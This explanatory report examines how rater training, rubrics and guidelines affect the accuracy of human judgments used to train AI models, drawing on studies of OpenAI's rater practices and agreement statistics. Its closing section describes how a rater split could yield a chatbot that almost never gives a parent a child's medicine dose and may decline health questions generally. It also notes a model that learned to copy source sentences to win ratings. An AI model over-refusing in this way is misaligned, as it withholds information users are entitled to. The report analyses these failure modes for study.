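# How Rater Training, Rubrics and Labeling Guidelines Affect the Accuracy of Human Judgments of AI Outputs

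## What does it mean for a human rater to be accurate?

Companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, pay people called raters to judge what the models write. Research papers also call them annotators, labelers, evaluators or assessors. Developers use their judgments to measure how good a model is and often to train it further. Raters usually work from a guideline, which is a set of written instructions on what to judge and how to decide. Some also work from a rubric, a set of criteria for judging a response. Many receive training, study worked examples and must pass a test before the paid work starts.

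Training, rubrics and guidelines are meant to make raters more accurate. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a rater's judgments match the reference labels, which are the answers that count as correct. Sometimes it is easy to see where a reference label could come from, as with the correct dose of a medicine. But raters also decide whether a joke is offensive, or whether a long answer is better than a short one, and it is much less clear that anyone has the correct answer to those questions.

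### The tasks, and where the judgments go

In a comparison task, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 such pairs, includes four raters' choices for each. The raters could also declare a tie, and they marked each preference as strong or slight.

In a scoring task, a rater gives a number to a single response. For HelpSteer2, another public dataset, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which studied both datasets, calculated HelpSteer2 preferences from the difference between two responses' scores.

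A criteria check is a narrower task in which the rater says whether a response meets a stated condition. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where raters judged whether a chatbot had broken rules such as "Do not offer financial advice".

A comparison shows which of two responses is better, but not whether either is good. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) also cites evidence that comparisons favor assertive or rhetorically striking text. Scores keep more detail, but one rater's 4 has to mean the same as another's, and a rater can rank responses correctly while scoring all of them too high.

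The best-known way to train on these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters judge a sample of responses, and the developer combines their judgments wherever several people saw the same item. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgments by giving each response a numerical score. When raters compare two responses, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Some newer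 methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

This procedure cannot distinguish good judgment from a habit that many raters share. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two such habits among the common sources of error in preference data: raters see longer answers as more helpful, and they prefer fluent answers even when those answers are wrong. If raters reliably pick the longer answer, longer answers receive higher rewards.

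### Agreement is a different quantity

Reference labels are expensive and sometimes unavailable, so projects often report agreement instead. Agreement is how often raters match each other, whether or not they are right. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label.

Percent agreement flatters raters when one label is very common. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 responses, each calls 90 of them acceptable, and they agree on 86. The counts must then look like this:

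| | Rater B: acceptable | Rater B: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: acceptable | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| Rater A: unacceptable | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two people who handed out 90 "acceptable" labels at random would agree a great deal too. They would both say "acceptable" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and both say "unacceptable" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a chance agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

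κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value reflects real disagreement, since at least one rater objected to 17 responses and both objected to only three of them. Kappa also depends heavily on how common each label is. If both raters had split their labels evenly between the two categories, chance agreement would be 0.50 and the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72.

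Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and weighted kappa counts large disagreements on a scale more heavily than small ones. Zhang and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so raters of these chatbot responses agreed only modestly beyond chance.

None of these statistics measures accuracy. Suppose each response in the example really is either acceptable or unacceptable. Exactly one rater is right on each of the 14 split items, and both are right or both are wrong on each of the other 86. The pair's average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 7% to 93%. When each item has one correct answer, low agreement limits how accurate the raters can be on average, but high agreement does not guarantee high accuracy.

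A low kappa is also hard to interpret. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement, notes that agreement statistics do not separate ambiguity in the material from unreliability in the raters. Careless raters labeling clear items can produce the same kappa as careful raters labeling ambiguous ones.

### Random and systematic error

Whether more raters help depends on the kind of mistake they make. Random error differs from rater to rater, so combining several judgments reduces it. Suppose three raters judge each item independently and each is right 75% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.75³ = 0.42, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, which is also 0.42, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With five such raters, the majority is right 90% of the time.

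Systematic error is error that many raters share in the same direction. Suppose a misreading of the guideline is so common that, on the items it touches, each rater is right only 40% of the time. The majority of three is then right with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.35, worse than a single rater. Five raters bring it down to 32%. (How an ambiguous guideline produces such a misreading is a subject of its own.)

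Overall accuracy can hide the harm that majority voting does when raters share a misreading. Suppose the misreading affects a fifth of the items, and raters are right 40% of the time on those and 75% of the time on the rest. If their errors are otherwise independent, taking the majority of three raters increases overall accuracy from 68% to 75%, but lowers accuracy on the affected items from 40% to 35%. Agreement between raters can also miss the problem. On yes-or-no questions, two independent raters who are each right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of items, while two who are each right only 20% of the time agree on 68%.

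*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) makes the same point about crowdsourced labeling and adds an intermediate case, in which each rater has their own consistent bias. For example, a teenager and a protective parent will rate the same films differently in predictable ways. A project can detect and correct for these biases, and voting still helps if they differ between raters. If raters share a bias, their errors lack the independence that voting relies on, and combining their labels can amplify the error.

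Some evidence suggests that even rating errors that look careless tend to go in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 raters scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. It contains a few pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the 281 paired ratings on them differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's control systems and 0 to a near-equivalent request in other technical language.

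The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, whereas purely random error should have left the two averages roughly equal. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is decent evidence that the noise isn't symmetric. It doesn't establish that the consistent raters were right, because a person can be consistently too strict and the comparison involved no reference labels. The paper also doesn't establish whether a reward model improves when developers drop or down-weight inconsistent raters.

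### Where the reference label comes from

All the arithmetic above depends on there being a correct answer. Coyne argues that developers rarely say what would make an answer correct, and distinguishes three roles a rater might have.

A developer may want raters to judge, for example, whether responses are harmful as the developer would, on far more items than the developer has time to read. Coyne calls this role extension. The reference label is the developer's own judgment, and an error is any departure from it. The developer can overrule a rater they think is wrong. It makes sense here to test raters against the developer's labels. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 InstructGPT model in these terms, saying that they were aligning it to their own preferences.

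A developer may instead use raters as a source of evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a stated dose is correct, the fact determines the reference label. The designer can be wrong about the fact too, so agreement with the designer's label is only a proxy for accuracy, and it makes sense to hire raters who know the subject. When raters are used this way, agreement among knowledgeable, independent raters is some evidence of accuracy, for the reason given in the 75% calculation.

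When raters' answers are used as evidence of what a community finds offensive, the aim is to estimate how views are distributed. A rater who sincerely reports that a word doesn't bother her has made no mistake, even if most people would object to it. The estimate goes wrong when the pool of raters is unrepresentative, or when the developer reduces a 60/40 split to a single verdict. If the developer instead asks a rater whether most people would find the word offensive, her answer is a prediction, which can be false.

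In Coyne's remaining role, authority, raters act like a small legislature. Their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are and whom they represent. They have no prior answer to match, so disagreeing with the designers or with other raters is no longer a sign of error. A rater can still misread the response, click the wrong button, or give an answer outside any reasonable view of harm. Coyne requires a random or representative selection of the public, and probably also the developer's consent to be bound by the result. An ordinary pool of hired raters would seldom meet both conditions.

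One question can involve more than one role. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether to decline is a question of policy, which Coyne assigns to authority on grounds of democratic legitimacy. A developer might reasonably object that withholding a settled fact is itself a failure of accuracy. The example still shows why it helps to break a judgment into parts before asking how accurate the raters are.

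Mixing the roles causes problems. If a developer recruits raters to represent the public and then removes those who disagree with the designers, the remaining raters no longer represent the public. Raters told to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" have to guess whose standard applies, and some will follow what they think is company policy while others use their own moral judgment. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain the low agreement that many projects report, which is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements to support it.

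### Guidelines that prescribe and guidelines that invite

A developer makes the same choice when writing the guideline. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive guidelines, under which raters apply one stated view whatever they personally think, from descriptive guidelines, under which raters give their own view. A social media company that needs to enforce its content policy wants prescriptive guidelines, while a researcher surveying beliefs about hate speech wants descriptive ones. They say that the creators of most language datasets have chosen neither approach, so the labels neither record a range of beliefs nor apply one belief consistently.

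To illustrate the contrast, they randomly assigned 60 UK-based crowd workers to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group got a short prompt asking whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group was asked whether a post met the criteria for hate speech and had detailed guidelines to consult. The control group was asked the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a brief definition.

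| Group | Average percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive, own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, brief definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Members of the control group had to apply a short definition, yet they agreed no better than people giving personal opinions. The researchers credit the detailed guidelines for the prescriptive group's high agreement. That is probably right, but the prescriptive group's prompt also told raters to disregard their own feelings about a post, and the control group's prompt did not.

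Röttger and colleagues chose only posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, which left more disagreement for a guideline to remove than an ordinary sample would. They also measured agreement without scoring the groups against reference labels, so a detailed guideline with a mistake in it could have produced the same 0.78. The result should carry over best to checking short AI responses against criteria, which is nearly the same task. It is weaker evidence about comparisons between two long answers, which involve many considerations at once.

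Disagreement between raters means different things under prescriptive and descriptive guidelines. Under a prescriptive guideline, it is a problem to fix, because either a rater has misapplied the guideline or the guideline is inadequate. Under a descriptive one, it may be what the researcher set out to collect, and kappa measures at best how subjective the task is. Prescriptive guidelines closely fit Coyne's extension role, while descriptive ones fit the authority role, and the evidence role when the evidence is about public opinion. Evidence about facts fits neither kind neatly, because a guideline can describe how to check a dose, but a dose isn't correct just because the guideline states it.

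### The case for keeping some disagreement

Researchers who call their position perspectivism object to reducing every item to one majority label. Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the data, such as ambiguous language or missing context; to the task, such as an unclear guideline or a confusing interface; and to the raters, whose values, backgrounds, fatigue and mistakes all affect their labels. Their survey also separates random variation from systematic variation, which has a pattern that a model could learn and is not necessarily an error.

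Part of the perspectivist case is that majority voting can discard better-informed judgments. Research that Röttger and colleagues cite found non-Black raters more likely to label African American English as toxic. In a pool of mostly non-Black raters, the majority label would carry that bias into the training data, and the people best placed to notice it would be outvoted. Experts can be outvoted in the same way on hard questions.

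The other part is how much disagreement reflects mistakes. Xu and colleagues reserve "annotation error" for labels given for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness or a misread instruction, and hold that the remaining variation "cannot and should not be eliminated". *Diverging Preferences* found that raters diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. After examining samples of these by hand, the researchers concluded that over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

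How many of these disagreements count as errors depends on the role the developer gave the raters. Suppose two raters split over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer. If the guideline asks for brevity, the rater who chose the long answer made an error. If the developer wanted to know what users like, neither did. The 75% therefore describes what people disagreed about, not how often they were wrong. Classifying the causes also took judgment. When three of the researchers labeled the causes in 50 new examples from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58.

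Reported accuracy is also hard to interpret on contested items. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on assembling preference data for reward models, divides a set of human-labeled pairs into objective and subjective ones. Labels from a combined human and machine process matched the original human labels on 87% of the objective pairs and 77% of the subjective ones. The lower match on subjective pairs doesn't necessarily mean more errors, because the original label on a disputed pair may record only one side of the dispute.

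Discarding rater disagreement measurably affects reward models. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored two responses about as far apart when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual label instead of the majority label. A language model trained on such rewards learns to strongly favor one group's preference. Reward models that predict a spread of scores were better at distinguishing the pairs raters disagreed about from those they agreed on.

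Some of the evidence for perspectivism is weaker than it looks. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three participants per prompt. At least two responses won majority approval for 85 of 107 prompts (79%). A reward model trained on a single winner would lose the others. The paper's opening example is persuasive, since Malaysia's independence can correctly be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. But participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, at least two responses would still have won majority approval for about 80% of prompts. The 79% figure therefore isn't enough to distinguish shared cultural perspectives from general leniency,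 and the argument has to rest on the reasons participants wrote down.

Keeping disagreement also assumes that raters hold the views their answers express, which Ghafouri and colleagues doubt for a good share of ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot conversations, they found 44 cases in which a rater had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One person scored the greeting "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100, so a reward model built around that person's perspective would preserve nothing useful. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference.

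They propose giving raters some of the same items twice. Even on a small subset, this would help separate settled views from answers made up on the spot. But it would not show whether raters understand the criteria as the developer intended. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "something the user can act on", will give the same answers both times.

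## How have AI developers chosen, instructed and supervised their raters?

Misunderstandings between researchers and raters caused problems in OpenAI's first attempt to train language models on human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that raters loved the resulting model's summaries but the researchers did not. OpenAI changed how it worked with raters in 2020 and again in 2022, and described both arrangements in some detail.

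### 2019: a few lines of instructions

Raters in the 2019 project saw a text with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best. In two tasks, they read excerpts from books and chose the happiest or the most vividly descriptive continuation. In the other two, they chose among summaries of Reddit posts or news articles.

The written instructions were a few lines long for each task. Raters were told that a good summary of a Reddit post is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and that a bad one includes information that isn't in the post. For the book excerpts, raters also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labeled, so the written instructions didn't fully define the task.

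Scale AI, a data-labeling company, handled quality control. It taught the task to a small group of trusted raters, had them label many samples, and kept the samples on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these into the work of a larger pool of freelancers as gold items, which are questions with a reference label, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. The researchers only sometimes supplied reference labels. If the trusted raters had misunderstood the task in the same way, freelancers who understood it would have scored worse on the gold items.

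For two of the tasks, the researchers checked the labels afterwards. They sampled 100 questions that five raters had each answered, and two researchers labeled every one.

| Who is compared | Happiest continuation | Reddit summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |

Raters judging the continuations agreed with the researchers more often than with each other, which would fit raters who had roughly the right standard but applied it inconsistently. On the summaries, they agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, which suggests they shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. Neither pattern is conclusive, because the figures involving researchers have a margin of error of about five points.

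Other results from the summary task also suggest a shared standard. The trained model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. At least two of three raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of articles. A majority also preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time.

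Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because that was quick. But raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy and none to penalize copying. Copied sentences are usually true, so a rater who followed the instructions literally had good reason to choose them. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries.

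Such problems were hard to catch in time because raters judged the model's output while it was still training. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. An earlier version, with scores from 1 to 10, had been worse in some ways. Raters could pass the checks with simple strategies when most scores clustered around 7 and 8, and their standards drifted as the model changed.

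The researchers also found it hard to do the task consistently themselves, because the four summaries often had different faults. They suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary instead. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst might still agree that both faults are real.

### 2020: close supervision

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with a much more hands-on approach. They wanted the best possible summaries by their own judgment, and hired raters because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. The raters' role here is a clear case of what Coyne calls extension.

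The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and on some comparisons they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Raters stayed on if they met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers.

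In the main task, raters first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then compared two summaries, giving their confidence on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show raters where they had disagreed. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours and sometimes on video calls. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers. They also repeated one type of comparison in most batches to see whether raters' standards were drifting, and found little change.

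The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no firm rule for trading one quality against another, and said raters would learn this through practice and feedback. In one difficult case, raters compared two summaries of a post by a bride-to-be who feared that shopping for a wedding dress would make her cry about her absent mother and offend her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the summary that covered more of the post but wrongly said she was unsure about trying on dresses. Three chose the one that was accurate but missed the post's general point.

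In the paper's best-known quality figure, raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The standard errors are two and four percentage points, so this isn't good evidence that raters agreed with researchers more than researchers agreed with each other. The 77% figure also covers only pairs of summaries from one early model. Across the data used to train the reward model, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

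It would be a mistake to set 77% directly against the 38% from 2019. Random choices agree half the time when there are two options and a quarter of the time when there are four. With those values for chance agreement, the kappa formula gives these rough equivalents for Reddit summaries:

| | 2019, four options | 2020, two options |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| A researcher and a rater | 0.17 | 0.54 (0.46 across the training data) |

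After this correction, the researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, but the raters' judgments were much closer to the researchers' in 2020. The correction doesn't adjust for any difference in difficulty between the two tasks, and the 2020 figures leave out comparisons in which either person expressed indifference.

Agreement between researchers also varied with the comparison, from about 65% for the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same trained model, to about 80% for the easiest, which compared a model's summary with a human-written one. This disagreement limits how often any rater can agree with the researchers. If two researchers agree on 65% of pairs, a rater can match both of them on those pairs but only one of them on the rest, so the rater's average agreement with the two is at most 82.5%.

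When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion therefore settled some of their disagreements, but it can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer.

Using several raters helped too. On comparisons with enough labels, taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. A gain of this size is about what one would expect if the raters' remaining errors were mostly random. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that researchers find it 84% of the time and raters 82%, and that all their errors are independent:

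| Agreement between | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 73% | 73% |
| Two raters | 70% | 72% |
| A rater and a researcher | 72% | 72% |
| The majority of three raters and a researcher | 78% | 77% |

The reported figures come from different subsets of the data, and real comparisons vary in difficulty, so the close fit is only suggestive. It also can't reveal a bias that raters and researchers share, because the raters are measured against the researchers' choices.

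Despite the gain from voting, Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Removing the labels of raters who agreed less often with the researchers didn't improve the reward model. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out.

### Did the supervision work?

Stiennon and colleagues attribute the high agreement to their procedure, which probably explains much of it. But they had no comparison group of raters doing the same task without the supervision, and much else had changed since 2019. Raters chose between two summaries instead of four and worked in large batches instead of while the model was being trained, and the models were larger.

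The posts also differed. In 2019, one human-written summary of a long post about a musician read "Emma music gud yes very love magic". For 2020, the researchers kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which would exclude that example. Simple copying now did poorly with raters on Reddit posts. Better supervision may have changed the raters' standard, but the human-written summaries had also become harder to beat.

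The closely supervised raters of 2020 still preferred a news article's first three sentences to its human-written summary, giving the sentences an average quality score of 6.23 out of 7 and the summaries 5.54. The researchers checked a sample of 143 judgments and looked closely at the 20 in which raters favored the opening sentences by three points or more. Thirteen of those 20 summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The summaries were highlights from news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers generally agreed with the raters. Some of the apparent rater error on news articles in 2019 may therefore have come from flaws in the summaries used as the benchmark.

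The two projects show that a research team can get hired raters to agree with its members about as much as the members agree with each other. They don't show which part of the procedure mattered, or how much less accurate the ratings would have been under a cheaper one.

### 2022: screening for InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had a broader task. InstructGPT had to answer whatever OpenAI's customers asked, including requests on sensitive subjects. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Scale and Upwork, a freelancing platform, after a screening test with four parts:

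- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers measured agreement with their own labels.
- They ranked several responses to the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers' labels.
- They wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on each of the first two parts and an average grade of 6 on the third, but these were soft cutoffs, and they made the final choice subjectively. Because they couldn't legally hire by demographic group, they used the fourth part to help assemble a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content in many areas.

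Successful candidates then went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task and could ask questions in a shared chat room. The instructions changed as the researchers received feedback and worked out what they wanted to measure. At first, for example, raters judged whether a response was "potentially harmful". The researchers replaced this question with narrower ones, such as whether the response denigrated a protected class or contained violent content, because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the response.

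Raters also put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same choice between two responses could therefore be correct under the instructions for one phase and an error under those for the other.

The final instructions were more specific about trade-offs than those of 2020. Raters were to choose the more helpful response over a more truthful or harmless one only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Two people can apply this test correctly and give different answers, so in Röttger and colleagues' terms it is a descriptive question inside a prescriptive guideline.

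As a check, the researchers hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

This might look like evidence against screening, but both figures measure agreement within a group. The test had selected people partly for agreeing with the researchers, and a group can agree with itself more while matching the researchers less. The unscreened raters may have shared a simple habit, such as choosing the longer answer. The screened raters may have noticed more problems and weighed them differently, or disagreed because the researchers had wanted a team familiar with different cultural groups. It is also possible that the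 screening did little, or that the vendors had already removed weak candidates from both groups. Deciding between these explanations would require both groups to judge the same responses, with reference labels to score them against. (Later experiments test screening more directly.)

Screening did not seem to affect the main result. Unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as screened raters. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group, so the preferences were shared beyond a few individuals. But raters can make many errors and still detect a large difference between two models, so these results are weak evidence of accuracy on close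 calls.

### What developers disclose now

Other developers made different choices in the same period. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. For its 2022 research, Anthropic recruited mainly the most prolific of a group of qualified US workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, Mechanical Turk. It didn't filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality, and it largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to get more varied data. Raters who apply their own definition of helpfulness can hardly be wrong about what it means, so an agreement figure for them would measure something different from OpenAI's.

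For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta tested candidates on reading, writing, sensitive topics and their understanding of the guidelines. The tests were for people who wrote example responses, and it is unclear whether the raters who compared responses also took them.

Later documentation contains much less about raters. Chalkidis found nothing further on how OpenAI chose or prepared raters in its documents on models from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (August 2025). Anthropic's documents on Claude 3 and Claude 4 say that outside platforms engage and manage its data workers. Google mentioned demographic diversity for some data collection and a set of best practices, but gave no details of rater training or screening for Gemini. The Gemma and Qwen documents did not describe how the companies hired, selected or prepared raters. Of the six families, only InstructGPT came with its full rater guidelines.

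Competition is an obvious reason for this lack of documentation. Chalkidis also suggests that developers may have little new to report, may care more about describing new capabilities, or may rely less on human labels. Meta, for example, said that models had generated most of the data for Llama 3's later stages of training. But journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource human labeling around the world, mainly to poorer countries, and developers don't acknowledge this in their documents. A company that documents little may therefore still use raters and train them well. Chalkidis's review is a working paper by one author and doesn't cover models released in the past year.

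Poor reporting is an older problem and isn't limited to AI companies. In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) examined papers from 2013 to 2018 that applied machine learning in fields from biomedicine to the humanities. They looked for evidence of established human labeling practices, such as written definitions with examples, training with interactive feedback, independent labeling of the same items, and a procedure for settling disagreements. For some of their questions about the papers, "no information" was among the most common answers.

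Geiger and colleagues built on a 2020 study of papers that used Twitter data. Among the papers with new human-labeled datasets, about 75% gave any information about who the labelers were, 55% said how many there were, and none reported what crowdworkers earned. Geiger and colleagues point out that they could only record what papers reported, so some teams may have trained their labelers carefully without mentioning it.

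## How does an ambiguous guideline produce systematic error?

During the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues amended their instructions whenever they proved confusing or inconsistent. If most raters interpret a confusing instruction the same way, their labels can agree with each other but still differ from what the researchers wanted.

### What makes an item ambiguous

An item is ambiguous when the guideline gives no single answer to it, even for an expert who knows the guideline. Ambiguity therefore depends on both the item and the guideline, and changing either one can remove it. Suppose raters must mark whether a response contains medical advice, and one response recommends drinking water for a headache. The item is ambiguous if the guideline contains only the words "medical advice". Adding "Count any suggestion for relieving a symptom" to the guideline removes the ambiguity.

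An item can be difficult even when the guideline is clear, because many raters can't find the answer. For example, an instruction to mark factual errors fully covers a response that misstates how two drugs interact, and a pharmacist would mark it. Better wording wouldn't help the other raters, who need more knowledge or more time.

Differences of opinion are also distinct from ambiguity. When raters must report whether a joke offends them personally, two who give different answers have both followed the guideline. The item becomes ambiguous only if raters can't tell whether the developer wants their own reaction or a prediction of other people's. A sentence with two meanings doesn't have to be an ambiguous item if the guideline has a rule for such sentences.

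*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) compares classifications of disagreement that draw similar distinctions, but the causes are much harder to tell apart in real data. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, note that researchers have no established method for separating disagreement caused by ambiguous text from disagreement caused by the guideline or raters' habits.

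### Where guidelines leave gaps

Many gaps in guidelines come from undefined terms. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that OpenAI's researchers asked raters to collect "diverse" responses, then had to specify what they meant and supply concrete examples. "Helpful" probably causes more trouble, because few raters would think to ask what it means.

A guideline can define its terms carefully and still miss a case. For example, its definition of a refusal might not cover responses that answer half of a question and decline the rest.

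Criteria can also conflict, and if the guideline doesn't rank them, each rater has to decide which matters most. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks a chatbot why. A rater might want the response to be accurate, refer the user to an expert and reduce anxiety. A reply that mentions a possible brain tumor does a poor job of reducing anxiety, while advice to relax and get some sleep may be inaccurate and fail to refer the user to an expert.

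A missing purpose is the easiest gap in a guideline to overlook, because every individual instruction may seem clear. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses a text stating that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty. Raters had to decide whether it followed that "58% of Columbia/HCA's beds are empty, said the report". The text mentions no report, but 97 of 100 raters accepted the inference. That label is sensible for a researcher who wants to know how people ordinarily understand text, but it is an error for a developer who wants to catch AI summaries that add invented details.

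### From a gap to a learned error

Suppose a guideline has the instruction "Prefer the more helpful response, but penalize harm." In one item, a parent asks a chatbot how much of a common fever medicine to give a child of a certain weight. Response A gives the correct dose and the daily maximum. Response B declines and suggests asking a pharmacist. The developer would want raters to choose A because the same information is on the package. However, the guideline has no rule for medical questions.

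The raters still have to choose. Suppose 70% of them penalize A because they consider it risky for a chatbot to state a child's dose, while the other 30% consider a correct dose both helpful and safe. The 70% share an intuition that children and medicine call for caution, and they will apply it again to the next question of this kind, so their error isn't random.

Voting then strengthens the more common reading. If five raters choose independently, the majority picks B 84% of the time. A single rater gives the developer's intended answer 30% of the time, but a majority of five gives it only 16% of the time. If the dataset stores only the majority label, its users can't see that three raters in ten understood the instruction differently. (Majorities of nine were wrong in an image-labeling study that a later section describes.)

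A reward model trained on these labels has no way to distinguish the raters' guess from the developer's policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference that best fits the labels depends on how many raters voted on each item:

| Raters per item | Labels favoring B | B's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 84% | 1.64 |
| 9 | 90% | 2.21 |

When each label is the majority vote of five raters, the reward model becomes almost twice as confident in the wrong answer as it would be with single labels. The developer then trains the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. Declining always scores higher on questions like this one, so a 70/30 split among raters can produce a chatbot that almost never tells a parent the dose.

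The error may also spread to questions other than the ones that caused it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) explains that when a reward only partly captures what developers want, the behaviors in the training data help determine what gets rewarded, and a model can maximize any feature that correlates with the intended one. In the medicine example, that feature might be mentioning a pharmacist at all, or declining health questions in general.

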